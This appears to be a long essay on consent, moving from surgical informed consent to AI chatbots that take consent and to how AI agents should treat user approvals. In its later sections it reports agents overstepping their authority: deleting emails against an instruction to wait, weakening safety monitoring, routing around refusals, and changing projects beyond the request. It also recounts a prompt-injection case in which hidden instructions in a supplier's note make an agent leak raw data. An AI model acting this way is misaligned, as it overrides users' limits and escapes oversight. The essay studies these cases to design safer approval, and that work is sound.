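Suppose the surgeon asks Irene to explain the operation and she gets something wrong. Whether she has consented depends on what she gets wrong. If she says he is only going to look inside her with a camera, she hasn't permitted him to remove anything, whatever she signed. If she knows her gallbladder is coming out but can't name a risk, most of these philosophers would say that she may still have consented, but that he still has to explain the risks.

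Millum and Bromwich conclude that few research participants have given invalid consent, despite the low scores in studies of understanding. This conclusion may be too optimistic even by their own standard. In the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled, about a quarter of participants did not know that taking part was voluntary. Someone who thinks she has no choice doesn't know that she is being asked for her consent, so she doesn't meet the first of the three conditions. Some of those people probably misread the question or forgot the answer, but the share is too large to dismiss.

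A person can act on invalid consent without behaving badly. Miller and Wertheimer imagine a neighbour who asks to borrow a lawn blower. The owner hears "lawn mower" and says yes, though she would never have lent him the blower. He does nothing wrong by taking it. Millum and Bromwich agree, and give a medical example. A middle-aged man has early Alzheimer's disease and can't hold the facts in mind long enough to decide, but he seems perfectly capable and nothing in his record suggests otherwise. If he has no idea what is going on, his consent is invalid, but a doctor who treats him has made an innocent mistake.

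Miller and Wertheimer think it matters more whether the neighbour acted permissibly than whether the consent was valid. Validity still matters once the mistake comes to light. If the neighbour had asked to keep the blower, the owner would now have reason to ask for it back. A surgeon can't undo the removal of a gallbladder, but a researcher who discovers that a participant never understood what he agreed to can stop the injections and ask him again. If his consent had been valid, she could carry on until he withdrew.

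A test therefore changes what a doctor may do, even if the patient understands no more than before. Before the test, the surgeon could reasonably believe that Irene had understood him. Afterwards he knows that she hasn't, so going ahead anyway wouldn't be an innocent mistake. Never testing patients doesn't by itself excuse a surgeon, because ignorance is an excuse only if he has taken reasonable steps to avoid it, and many studies have now shown how often explanations fail. Millum and Bromwich warn that researchers who keep using methods they know people can't follow, when better ones are available, risk exerting the kind of control that invalidates consent.

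Doctors must try harder to help patients understand when the patients have more to lose. In their 2021 paper, Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has drug-resistant epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains it, and he barely skims the form. He may know enough to permit the surgery, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him without checking further, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and Billy could make a terrible decision. This duty is weak when someone is giving samples to a biobank, which may be why so many experts on the biobank panel were unwilling to exclude people who failed the test.

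Dougherty thinks that a doctor who learns that a patient hasn't understood should often try again, perhaps by talking through a leaflet the patient couldn't follow, but that at some point the patient may decide to accept the risk of not understanding. If Irene still can't describe a bile duct injury after a second attempt, and says she wants the operation without another explanation, the surgeon may go ahead. She should at least know that something serious could go wrong, roughly how likely it is, and that she could keep her gallbladder.

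## AI systems that explain procedures and seek consent

A surgeon with ten patients on his list may not have time to explain a bile duct injury twice, but software can repeat the explanation. Researchers have been testing whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some of the work of getting consent. A model that drafts or simplifies a form words the disclosure, and one that answers patients' questions does some of the explaining. A model that conducts the consent conversation also checks what the patient has understood, asks for her permission, and may record her answer.

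Most of the research evaluates what the models write rather than how patients use it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Ten were about consent documents, 18 about answers to common questions, and only five about people going through a consent process with an AI system. Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or competing models of the time, which much stronger models have since replaced.

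### Drafting the form

Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025) summarise two early results in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*. In 2023 Decker and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's descriptions of six common operations required a reading level of grade 12.9, compared with 15.7 for the surgeons' own. In 2024 Mirza and colleagues used GPT-4 to lower the reading level of a Rhode Island health system's surgical consent form from grade 12.6 to 6.7 without introducing errors.

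Writing plain English is no longer the main difficulty for models, and later work has paid more attention to errors and omissions in the plain versions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports that human revision improved AI-written consent materials. Translation quality varied so much between languages that professionals still had to check the translations. In a survey described in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, more than 80 per cent of participants said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial forms had improved their understanding. However, the model made errors when it went beyond the text of the form.

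Patients can't easily catch such errors, because they can judge whether a page is easy to read but not whether it omits a risk they have never heard of. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* notes that certified specialists were generally more critical of ChatGPT's work than lay users were.

The START trial suggested that rewriting a consent form may add little when staff are there to explain, so even faultless AI drafting will probably help most where no one is available to do so.

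### Answering questions

Randomised trials have let patients ask a chatbot questions, usually before they see the doctor. Busch and colleagues tested this with 86 patients before CT scans. *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a trial with 130 patients before anaesthesia. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports a trial in Shanghai with 268 men awaiting prostate removal. Dababneh and colleagues describe two more trials. The table gives the result with AI first.

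| Source | Procedure | Understanding | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues | CT scan | Patients' own rating, 8.81 v. 8.93 out of 10 | 2 min v. 3 min 15 s |
| Ke | Anaesthesia | Patients' own rating, no gap above 0.12 on a 5-point scale | 19.3 min less, including paperwork |
| The ASCO Post | Prostate removal | No comprehension test reported | 10.8 v. 19.4 min |
| Dababneh and colleagues | Vasectomy | Clinicians' rating, 8.8 v. 6.7 | 7.7 v. 10.6 min |
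| Dababneh and colleagues | Coronary angiography | Better comprehension of risks with AI | Not reported |

The trials provide fairly convincing evidence of time savings, but much less evidence about understanding. In Ke's trial, patients who used a chatbot before the usual consultation felt about as well informed as patients who had only the consultation. Ke also reports that the first group's scores after the chatbot alone did not differ significantly from the other group's scores after the consultation. But patients rated their own understanding, and patients often overrate what they know. One item, for example, asked whether they could recall and explain the key risks, without asking them to do so.

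The angiography trial comes closest to measuring demonstrated understanding, and its result favours the chatbot. Dababneh and colleagues had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they rated, mainly because patients and staff knew who was using the AI.

Several trials measured anxiety instead. In the Shanghai trial, the median score on a standard anxiety questionnaire was 3.5 with the AI system and 6.5 without it. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, a small trial, found that patients who used ChatGPT before knee replacement were less anxious and understood osteoarthritis better, though osteoarthritis is the disease and not the operation. Being calm is good for patients, but a patient may be calm because she has underestimated the risk. The 2026 review of health chatbots found that replies that readers rated as more empathetic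 were sometimes further from the scientific consensus and potentially more harmful.

Doctors reassured patients better than a chatbot did before CT scans. When patients were asked about remaining worries, those who had seen a doctor averaged 8.30 out of ten and those who had used only the chatbot averaged 6.46, with higher scores meaning fewer worries. The chatbot based its answers on passages it looked up in approved information sheets, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Its designers had also told it to keep its answers short, which may not be what a worried person wants.

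Patients asked the Shanghai system 3,507 questions, an average of about 13 each. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, point out that patients often keep "trivial queries" from doctors for fear of wasting the doctors' time. Irene might well have typed a question about lifting her father that she would never have asked a hurried surgeon.

Chatbots tend to lecture unless instructed otherwise. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* tested them on common cancer operations and found that their replies were mostly monologues. Only one reply, from ChatGPT, included any check that the user had understood. A hospital could fix this by instructing its system to use teach-back with every patient, since software has time for the two and a half minutes that teach-back takes.

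### The Consent-GPT argument

In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask whether software could conduct most of the consent conversation. They imagine Jane, who has decided with her doctor to have her fallopian tubes tied. Instead of a short talk with a junior doctor, she gets an app that she can question at home for weeks. A transcript goes into her medical records, and on the day of the operation her doctor briefly confirms that she wants to go ahead.

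By the time Jane opens the app, she and her doctor have discussed her options and what she wants. She still has to go through the details and sign the form, a step British surgeons often leave to a junior doctor who will not be operating. Juniors often do this badly. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 per cent of whom had sought consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another survey, 73.3 per cent of Irish surgical interns said nobody had ever supervised them while they took consent.

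An app could give patients more time and more consistent information, and would leave a complete record. Allen and colleagues therefore think that when the conditions for delegating to a junior are met, delegating to a language model would probably be better. If the evidence supports this, doctors might have a duty to prefer the model.

Doing better than an untrained junior doctor is a low standard. It shows that the app might be an improvement, but not that it is good enough. If most trainees don't know the risks they are supposed to explain, the hospital could train them, or the surgeon could explain the risks himself.

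The app also can't meet all the conditions for delegating to a junior. The GMC says that a delegate must feel competent to do the task and must agree to refer to a colleague when necessary. Allen and colleagues accept that a language model can't assess its own abilities or take responsibility as a junior can. Designers can partly make up for these limits. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes RESPECT, a consent assistant that answers from approved sources and can decline questions outside its scope.

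In Allen and colleagues' simulated conversation, a patient named Jane types that she isn't sure she wants the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app sensibly replies that the decision is hers and suggests talking to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor. A good junior doctor would also stop and tell the surgeon. Allen and colleagues want the system to refer any concern it can't settle, and this is surely one, but the app leaves Jane to raise it herself.

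Some courts would not let a surgeon delegate consent even to a junior colleague. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), as Allen and colleagues describe it, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled against a neurosurgeon, Steven Toms, because he had not personally given his patient enough information. He had left part of the consent process, including the form, to his physician assistant, who failed to indicate which surgical approach the patient had chosen. Allen and colleagues conclude that a court that won't let a surgeon delegate to a qualified person is unlikely to let him delegate to a language model. But a surgeon could presumably still give patients a chatbot, as he gives them a leaflet, if he also explains the operation himself. Busch and colleagues report a similar position in Munich, where the law requires radiologists to obtain written consent and the chatbot could only supplement the consultation.

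### What difference the speaker makes

*Beyond algorithmic trust* (Sassi, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), a published reply to the Consent-GPT paper, argues that the paper seriously underestimates the interpersonal side of trust. *Large language models for surgical informed consent* raises a related worry about simulated empathy. A chatbot that has never felt fear can write that it understands how frightening surgery is, and a patient may trust it more as a result.

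In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the speaker's identity matters to the public. They showed 376 people in the UK a consent conversation about gallbladder removal, written entirely by GPT-4. Everyone read the same words, but some were told the speaker was the surgeon, others a junior doctor, and others an AI app.

When the surgeon sought consent, 86 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that it was valid, and 89 per cent did when the junior sought it. For the app, 63 per cent strongly agreed and another 25 per cent somewhat agreed. The gap in satisfaction was much larger. About 89 per cent strongly agreed that they would be satisfied with the surgeon, compared with 45 per cent for the app. The design, if anything, favoured the app, because its patient had two weeks to ask questions, whereas the human conversations lasted ten minutes on the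 morning of surgery.

Most people therefore seem to think that a patient can give valid consent through an AI system, but would rather not do so themselves. That fits the waiver account quite well, because the patient knew what the surgeon was going to do and agreed to it, regardless of who or what explained it. Her dislike of the process is a reason to offer her a person to talk to, but it doesn't make the operation an assault.

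### Can a chatbot be the other party?

A chatbot can meet several of the communicative norms. It can use words that Irene knows, stick to what she asked about and give accurate figures. It can start with a short explanation and add detail when she asks, at any hour and in her own language.

Honesty is harder to apply, because it partly depends on not intending to mislead, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. This may not matter much for Irene. If the hospital sets up its chatbot to play down the long cut so that fewer patients cancel, the hospital has deceived her, as it would with a dishonest leaflet. If the chatbot invents a figure and nobody notices, she has a false belief, but perhaps nobody lied to her. Her permission might still be valid despite a small error of that kind, provided the surgeon had good reason to rely on the system.

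Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, think the deception is more fundamental, at least for robots with faces and gestures. People who deal with each other expect both sides to be vulnerable, and a robot that acts friendly encourages this expectation although it cannot be vulnerable itself. They consider physical robots more persuasive than software on a screen, so the argument applies less strongly to an app, but it still gives designers a reason to leave out expressions of feeling.

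A chatbot has more trouble than a doctor answering for what it has told someone. In the simulated conversation, the app tells Jane that having her tubes tied won't affect her menstrual cycle. When she later complains that it never warned her that her periods might change, the app apologises if she feels that the information was incomplete, and tells her that most women notice no change. A junior doctor who had said the same things could explain herself to Jane and could face discipline if she had been careless, but the app's apology has no consequences for anyone.

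A defender of the chatbot could reply that hospitals already make commitments through letters and websites, which nobody expects to have a conscience. If the hospital authorises the chatbot to speak for it and pays when the answers are wrong, Irene has someone to hold responsible. This seems right, but it makes the hospital the party to the transaction and the chatbot its way of communicating. In the survey paper, Allen and her co-authors similarly assume that clinicians remain responsible, and they note that on many philosophical accounts an AI system can't "take" consent because it can't bear moral responsibility.

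Irene's consent can be valid even if the chatbot is not a party to it. She can permit the surgeon to operate by typing into an app, just as the motorcycle's owner could permit a ride by leaving a note. But the surgeon is then bound by what she typed. Suppose she writes that no students may watch, and the app replies "Noted". If the surgeon brings in students, he does so without her permission, even if he hasn't read the transcript and doesn't know she objected.

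The physician has to know what the patient and the system told each other, which limits how much time he can save. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose that the patient see the physician first and then use the system, which writes a report on her questions, her concerns and any gaps in her understanding. The physician reads the report, talks to her about what remains unclear, and gets the final confirmation himself. This division of labour is good if he actually reads the report. The survey paper warns that busy clinicians may come to rely on such systems uncritically, and a surgeon who only glances at each report before approving it would be responsible for the consent mainly in name.

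### The transcript as a new form

A transcript is much better evidence than a signature. It would have helped the judge in Petrena Keane's case, where the surgeon barely remembered the consultations. In Rosina Harris's case, it would have shown that her father asked for her to come back "whole", but not that he and the doctor understood the word differently.

Like a printed list of risks, a transcript can also mislead, because it shows that words appeared on a screen but not that anyone read them. Allen and colleagues recognise that patients may click through a conversation as they do terms and conditions, and they suggest attention checks and follow-up questions. Their own sample script encourages some of this clicking, since it tells Jane that by consenting she acknowledges understanding the procedure, whether or not she does.

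An AI system can quiz patients about a procedure instead of taking their word that they understand it. But if a hospital requires a score of, say, 80 per cent before surgery, staff have a reason to get patients to that score, and a system that repeats the questions until a patient passes may teach her only the answers. The hospital could then report that every patient had passed, but the scores would be no better evidence of understanding than a pre-printed list of risks. A low score is more useful than a high one because the surgeon can use it to decide what to discuss with the patient.

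Summaries can also be inaccurate or incomplete. In Ke's trial, clinicians found inaccuracies, all minor or moderate, in the documentation of 16.9 per cent of encounters. If a surgeon reads only the summary and it leaves out "no students", he won't know that Irene set this condition. Hospitals should keep the full conversation and let patients correct the summary before anyone relies on it.

### Consent to diagnostic AI

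AI systems also examine patients' scans and test results, often without the patients' knowledge. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss systems whose diagnoses or referrals staff may act on before any clinician has reviewed them. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in places that have no radiologist. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells patients that an AI system has classified them or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human to check the result. The paper also describes similar gaps in screening for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, and in chatbots that assess symptoms by phone in Ghana. Its evidence comes mostly from studies and guides about the systems, and Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region experience them.

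They argue that patients have a right to know that such a system is involved, to refuse it, and to seek human review. The waiver account supports the right to know more clearly than it supports a separate consent form for every algorithm. A patient who agrees to a chest X-ray has agreed that someone will interpret it, and she doesn't normally have to approve the radiologist's software, just as Irene doesn't have to approve the metal clips. But she is entitled to assume that a clinician will look at the result before anyone acts on it, so the clinic should tell her if no clinician will.

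A right to refuse is worth less where there is no radiologist, because a patient who turns down the software may get no reading at all. She could still benefit from knowing that her all-clear came from software that misses some cases, because that gives her a reason to come back if a cough doesn't go away.

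## What an AI agent should count as permission

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or sending messages, so it has to work out what the user has permitted. Software that reads an X-ray, by contrast, produces a finding that people or other systems then act on.

Nadia, an invented office manager, asks an AI agent to deal with a shared folder that is almost full. The agent plans to delete everything that nobody has opened for two years. A prompt on her screen reads "Clean up the shared folder?", and she clicks "Approve", expecting to lose some duplicates and old drafts. The plan would also delete the only copies of 41 interviews that her colleague Tom recorded. Has she given the agent permission to delete them?

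### Three tests

Under the record test, the agent may go ahead because the system logged an approval. The understanding test requires Nadia to be able to show that she understands what will happen. She can't, because if asked, she would say that the agent would delete some duplicates. The transaction test requires the agent to have made the relevant effects plain in its request, and Nadia to have replied to that request. The approval fails this test too, because the box did not mention recordings. Because consent is opaque, agreeing to a clean-up does not mean agreeing to every deletion the agent thinks a clean-up involves.

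Small changes to the story make the tests disagree:

| What happens | Record | Understanding | Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box says only "Clean up the shared folder?" and Nadia approves | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The box says that 41 recordings have no other copy. Nadia sees that it is about deleting files, skips the details and approves | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Nadia already knows about the recordings and tells the agent to delete everything old. It logs nothing and asks nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail |

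In the second version, the agent has done its part and Nadia has chosen not to know. If the recordings were hers, most philosophers who allow chosen ignorance would say that she had permitted the deletion. But if she clicked by reflex, without noticing what the box was about, she wasn't replying to that request, and the agent can't tell from the click which happened.

The third version resembles the case of the surgeon who needs no explanation of her own gallbladder operation. Nadia knows what she is asking for, so she seems to have permitted it. The transaction test should therefore let an agent skip an explanation that the user doesn't need. But the agent would have to know that Nadia understands her request, and asking her is usually the easiest way to find out.

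The tests also differ in how much time and work they take. A log takes almost none of Nadia's time. The transaction test interrupts her once and gives her something to read, and the agent has to find out which files have copies before it asks. The understanding test takes the most time, since she would have to explain the plan back before the agent did anything. If she only wanted to clear out her own old drafts and didn't care which ones went, requiring this would be paternalistic as well as slow.

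### How people answer permission requests

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents often ask before they run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

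These figures are self-reported by volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the real ones are probably worse. In the same survey, 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had longer to talk about it, described only partial understanding or none.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most commands are safe, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and the 97 per cent therefore does not measure how often people approve prompts without reading them.

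In an experiment that comes closer to measuring inattention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one ordinary prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Early in a session about 17 per cent of testers caught the command, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5 per cent did.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Nadia does, and people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is still hard to dismiss, because the testers had the same amount at stake throughout a session.

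A logged approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the request. In a study by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped had explicit human approval and would pass the record test.

However, Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably just wanted a different design, but they must have looked at the plan to know that. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 69.2 per cent said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. These results suggest that an agent should ask less often and about larger decisions, although neither source tested this directly.

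### Requests that state the consequences

Nadia's box named the task but not its effects. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues studied a subtler version of this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

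Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. The plainest screen briefly described the next action. The second added the exact details of that action, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the facts from that log into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

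| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. After adjustment, the stated consequence did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but this gap is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also decided about five seconds faster with the consequence than with the log. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, and participants approved 7 out of 30 of these with either screen.

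This is encouraging for the transaction test, which requires the agent to say what matters instead of giving the user a log to interpret. But even with the best screen, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Like a good explanation in a hospital, a plain statement of the effects makes it more likely that people know what they are permitting, but doesn't guarantee it.

Fuller screens also take more time and block some legitimate work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and people behave as they did in the study. They would approve five or six of the unsafe requests if shown the short description, and two or three if shown the stated consequence. The stated consequence would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would spend nearly five more hours deciding and wrongly refuse about 58 more safe requests. This is only a rough calculation,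 because people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably be less attentive than the volunteers were. It still suggests using the fuller screen only for requests where a mistake would be serious.

The statement of consequences also has to be true. Hossain and colleagues take it from a separate monitor that records what the agent does and tracks where each file came from, never from the agent's own account. In their tests, the monitor caught 89.2 per cent of violations. A confident but incomplete summary could mislead a user more than a bare prompt would, so they want every claim on the screen to link to evidence and every gap to be marked.

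### Instructions as signals

Nadia's words are both an instruction and evidence of what she wants. OpenAI builds on this idea in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Nadia presumably wants some free space in the folder and wants her colleagues to keep their work, so an agent that followed the Spec well would not read "clean up" as applying to Tom's recordings.

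Signals differ from permissions, however. An agent that treated everything as evidence might delete files that Nadia never mentioned because it predicted that she would agree. It would make the same mistake as Manson's surgeon, who promised to take a patient's signed form into account. The Spec guards against this in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which says that a model may help a user reflect but must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

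One way to combine these ideas is to let an agent use its guesses about Nadia's values to do less than her words allow, or to ask her, but never to do more. It could still take the small steps that any such instruction obviously includes, like opening files to see what they are. This rule is an inference from the Spec and the waiver account of consent, and OpenAI does not put it that way. It also doesn't describe how agents behave now, since KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

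Agents sometimes exceed even clear instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an experiment at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents acted outside the authority users had given them in 19.2 per cent of test runs. It also reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway, apparently because her inbox was so large that the instruction to wait dropped out of its working memory. OpenAI said some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026.

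Yue's case is a reason to store a user's restrictions where the agent can't lose them, and to show them again whenever it asks for approval. Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen shows them by quoting the original instruction word for word.

### What a yes or a no covers

One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its technical permissions but went beyond the request. Access to a folder determines which files an agent can change, and the agent learns which changes the user wants from the instruction. Similarly, a surgeon's ability to reach an appendix doesn't give him permission to remove it.

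Refusals have a scope as well. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If Nadia says no when the agent asks to delete the recordings, and it then compresses them until nobody can make out the voices, it has technically obeyed her. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Until agents offer that choice, it would be safer for them to treat a refusal as covering any other step with the same effect.

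An agent can also do something other than what the user approved. If Nadia approves a list of 200 files and the agent later adds Tom's recordings, her approval was only for the original list. A system can prevent this by tying each approval to the exact action and asking again if the action changes.

### Records between agents

Agents also deal with other agents. Suppose Nadia's agent decides to move the old files to a storage company, whose own agent handles the request. The company's terms say that it deletes anything unused for 90 days, and nobody shows them to Nadia. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes a formal record of consent for such exchanges. Applied to the storage company, it would work like this:

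1. The company publishes its terms as separate clauses, along with a code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters a word.
2. Nadia's agent records, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. If it disputes a clause, the company blocks the services that the clause governs.
3. Before each action, the agent logs which clause it checked, whether the clause allows the action, and why.

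Kadaboina calls an ordinary record of agreement "proof of acceptance" and the action-by-action log "proof of adherence." The idea came from building a system that recorded exactly which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted. Those records showed nothing about what anyone had understood, since the median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, whereas software can read every clause each time.

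In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted terms that prohibited combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. When it later tried to request an analysis for that purpose, the system blocked the request and recorded the clause. The system allowed a request for statistical analysis of the same data.

Such records can show which terms an agent accepted, what it wrote down before each action and, if digitally signed, whether anyone changed an entry later. They can't show that the agent understood anything, because it fills in "understood" itself, just as a patient ticks a box. Kadaboina admits that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then break it, but thinks the record would make its bad faith easier to prove. Kadaboina also says that proof of adherence proves compliance, which is too strong, because it proves only that the agent wrote down a reason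 for thinking it complied.

Kadaboina raises another problem that hospitals hardly face. An agent that accepts the terms on Monday may be running on a different model by Thursday, and the new model may interpret a clause differently. The proposal requires new consent whenever the model, its tools or its settings change, but the storage company has to rely on the agent to report what it is running on.

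Nadia learns nothing from any of this unless somebody shows it to her, but the law may bind her anyway. Kadaboina points out that under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract that binds a person who doesn't know about it. So she might owe the storage company money under terms she has never seen. In Faden and Beauchamp's language, that could be effective consent without any autonomous authorization. Businesses need some rule about when they can rely on agents, but a rule about who has to pay doesn't show that Nadia agreed to lose the files after 90 days.

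### How far the medical analogy goes

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a patient's consent as covering a specific procedure with known risks, performed by identifiable practitioners within a set time. The paper contrasts this with consent to the use of personal data in training AI, but an AI agent's work also differs from surgery.

The stakes are usually much lower with AI agents than in medicine. If an agent gives a file a bad name, someone can rename it. A doctor doesn't ask before looking at a mole on a patient's cheek, and an agent doesn't need to ask before opening each file. But a few actions, such as deleting a company's main database, could do more damage than most surgeries, so the stakes also vary more than they do on a surgical ward.

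Repetition matters more, because Irene's surgeon asked for her consent to one operation, whereas Anthropic says that coding agents can ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A hospital can reasonably try to improve every consent conversation, but if an agent's designers make every request longer, users may have too little attention left for the important ones. At the median times in the approval study, 100 requests would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the stated consequence.

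Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, and the agent can often choose a reversible method. Removing a gallbladder is permanent, but an agent can move old files into a bin for 30 days instead of erasing them. This protects Nadia better than another warning would, even if she approves without thinking, as long as somebody notices what is missing within the 30 days. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend telling users in permission requests whether and how they can reverse an action.

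The analogy is weakest when other people's rights are at stake. Irene can permit surgery because the body is hers, but Nadia can waive only what people owe to her, and the recordings are Tom's. Even if the agent lists all 41 recordings, explains that no copies exist, and has her repeat this back before she approves, so that she passes all three tests, Tom still loses his interviews without having agreed to anything.

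She might have the authority to delete the recordings if their employer owns them and managing the folder is her job. That authority would come from her position, not from her understanding of the plan. So before applying any of the tests, the agent has to settle whether the person has the authority to give permission. This question sometimes arises in medicine, as when one person's genetic test reveals a parent's disease, but it comes up all the time for an agent working in a shared folder or a company inbox.

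The Model Spec partly answers this question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people an action affects. But Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects. That is reasonable for side effects on the user herself. If Nadia tells the agent not to worry about side effects, her permission covers the loss of her own files but not Tom's, because she can't accept that loss for him.

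### Matching the test to the risk

Records are worth keeping for every action. They take little effort to keep, and without them Tom could never find out what had happened to his interviews. In the survey, 57.9 per cent of practitioners wanted lasting logs of what their agents do. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, agrees that logs support oversight but argues that they are not enough. The person in charge also needs to understand the situation and have the power and authority to intervene. Nadia, for example, could have pressed "Deny", but she didn't know there was any reason to.

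The transaction test is the best general standard for actions that need approval. The agent made the plan, so it can usually explain what the plan will do better than the user can. The test also doesn't require Nadia to read more about her own files than she wants to. Its main weakness is that a user may click to approve without taking in the request, which becomes more likely the more often an agent asks.

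The understanding test deals with that weakness, but people would tolerate it only if it were rare. Before a serious and permanent deletion, the agent could ask Nadia to type what will happen to the files that have no other copy. That would take her perhaps 20 seconds, and she couldn't get past it with a reflexive click. If she had to do it 100 times a day, though, she would learn to paste in the answer.

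Putting these points together suggests a scheme like this for the shared folder:

| What the agent wants to do | What it should have first |
|---|---|
| Move Nadia's old drafts to a bin she can restore them from | Her instruction, and a log |
| Permanently delete her old drafts | A request that states the effects, and her reply to it |
| Permanently delete her only copy of years of work | The same, plus her own short account of what will go |
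| Delete Tom's only copies | Permission from Tom, or from someone with authority over the recordings |

Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. It is an inference from the approval experiment, the waiver account and the studies of programmers. Office workers like Nadia may behave differently from programmers.

It also depends on sorting the requests correctly. The agent shouldn't do this alone, because an agent that has misread the task will probably misjudge the risk too. An automated check like Anthropic's could do much of the sorting. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two methods, so users may have chosen manual approval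 for riskier work.

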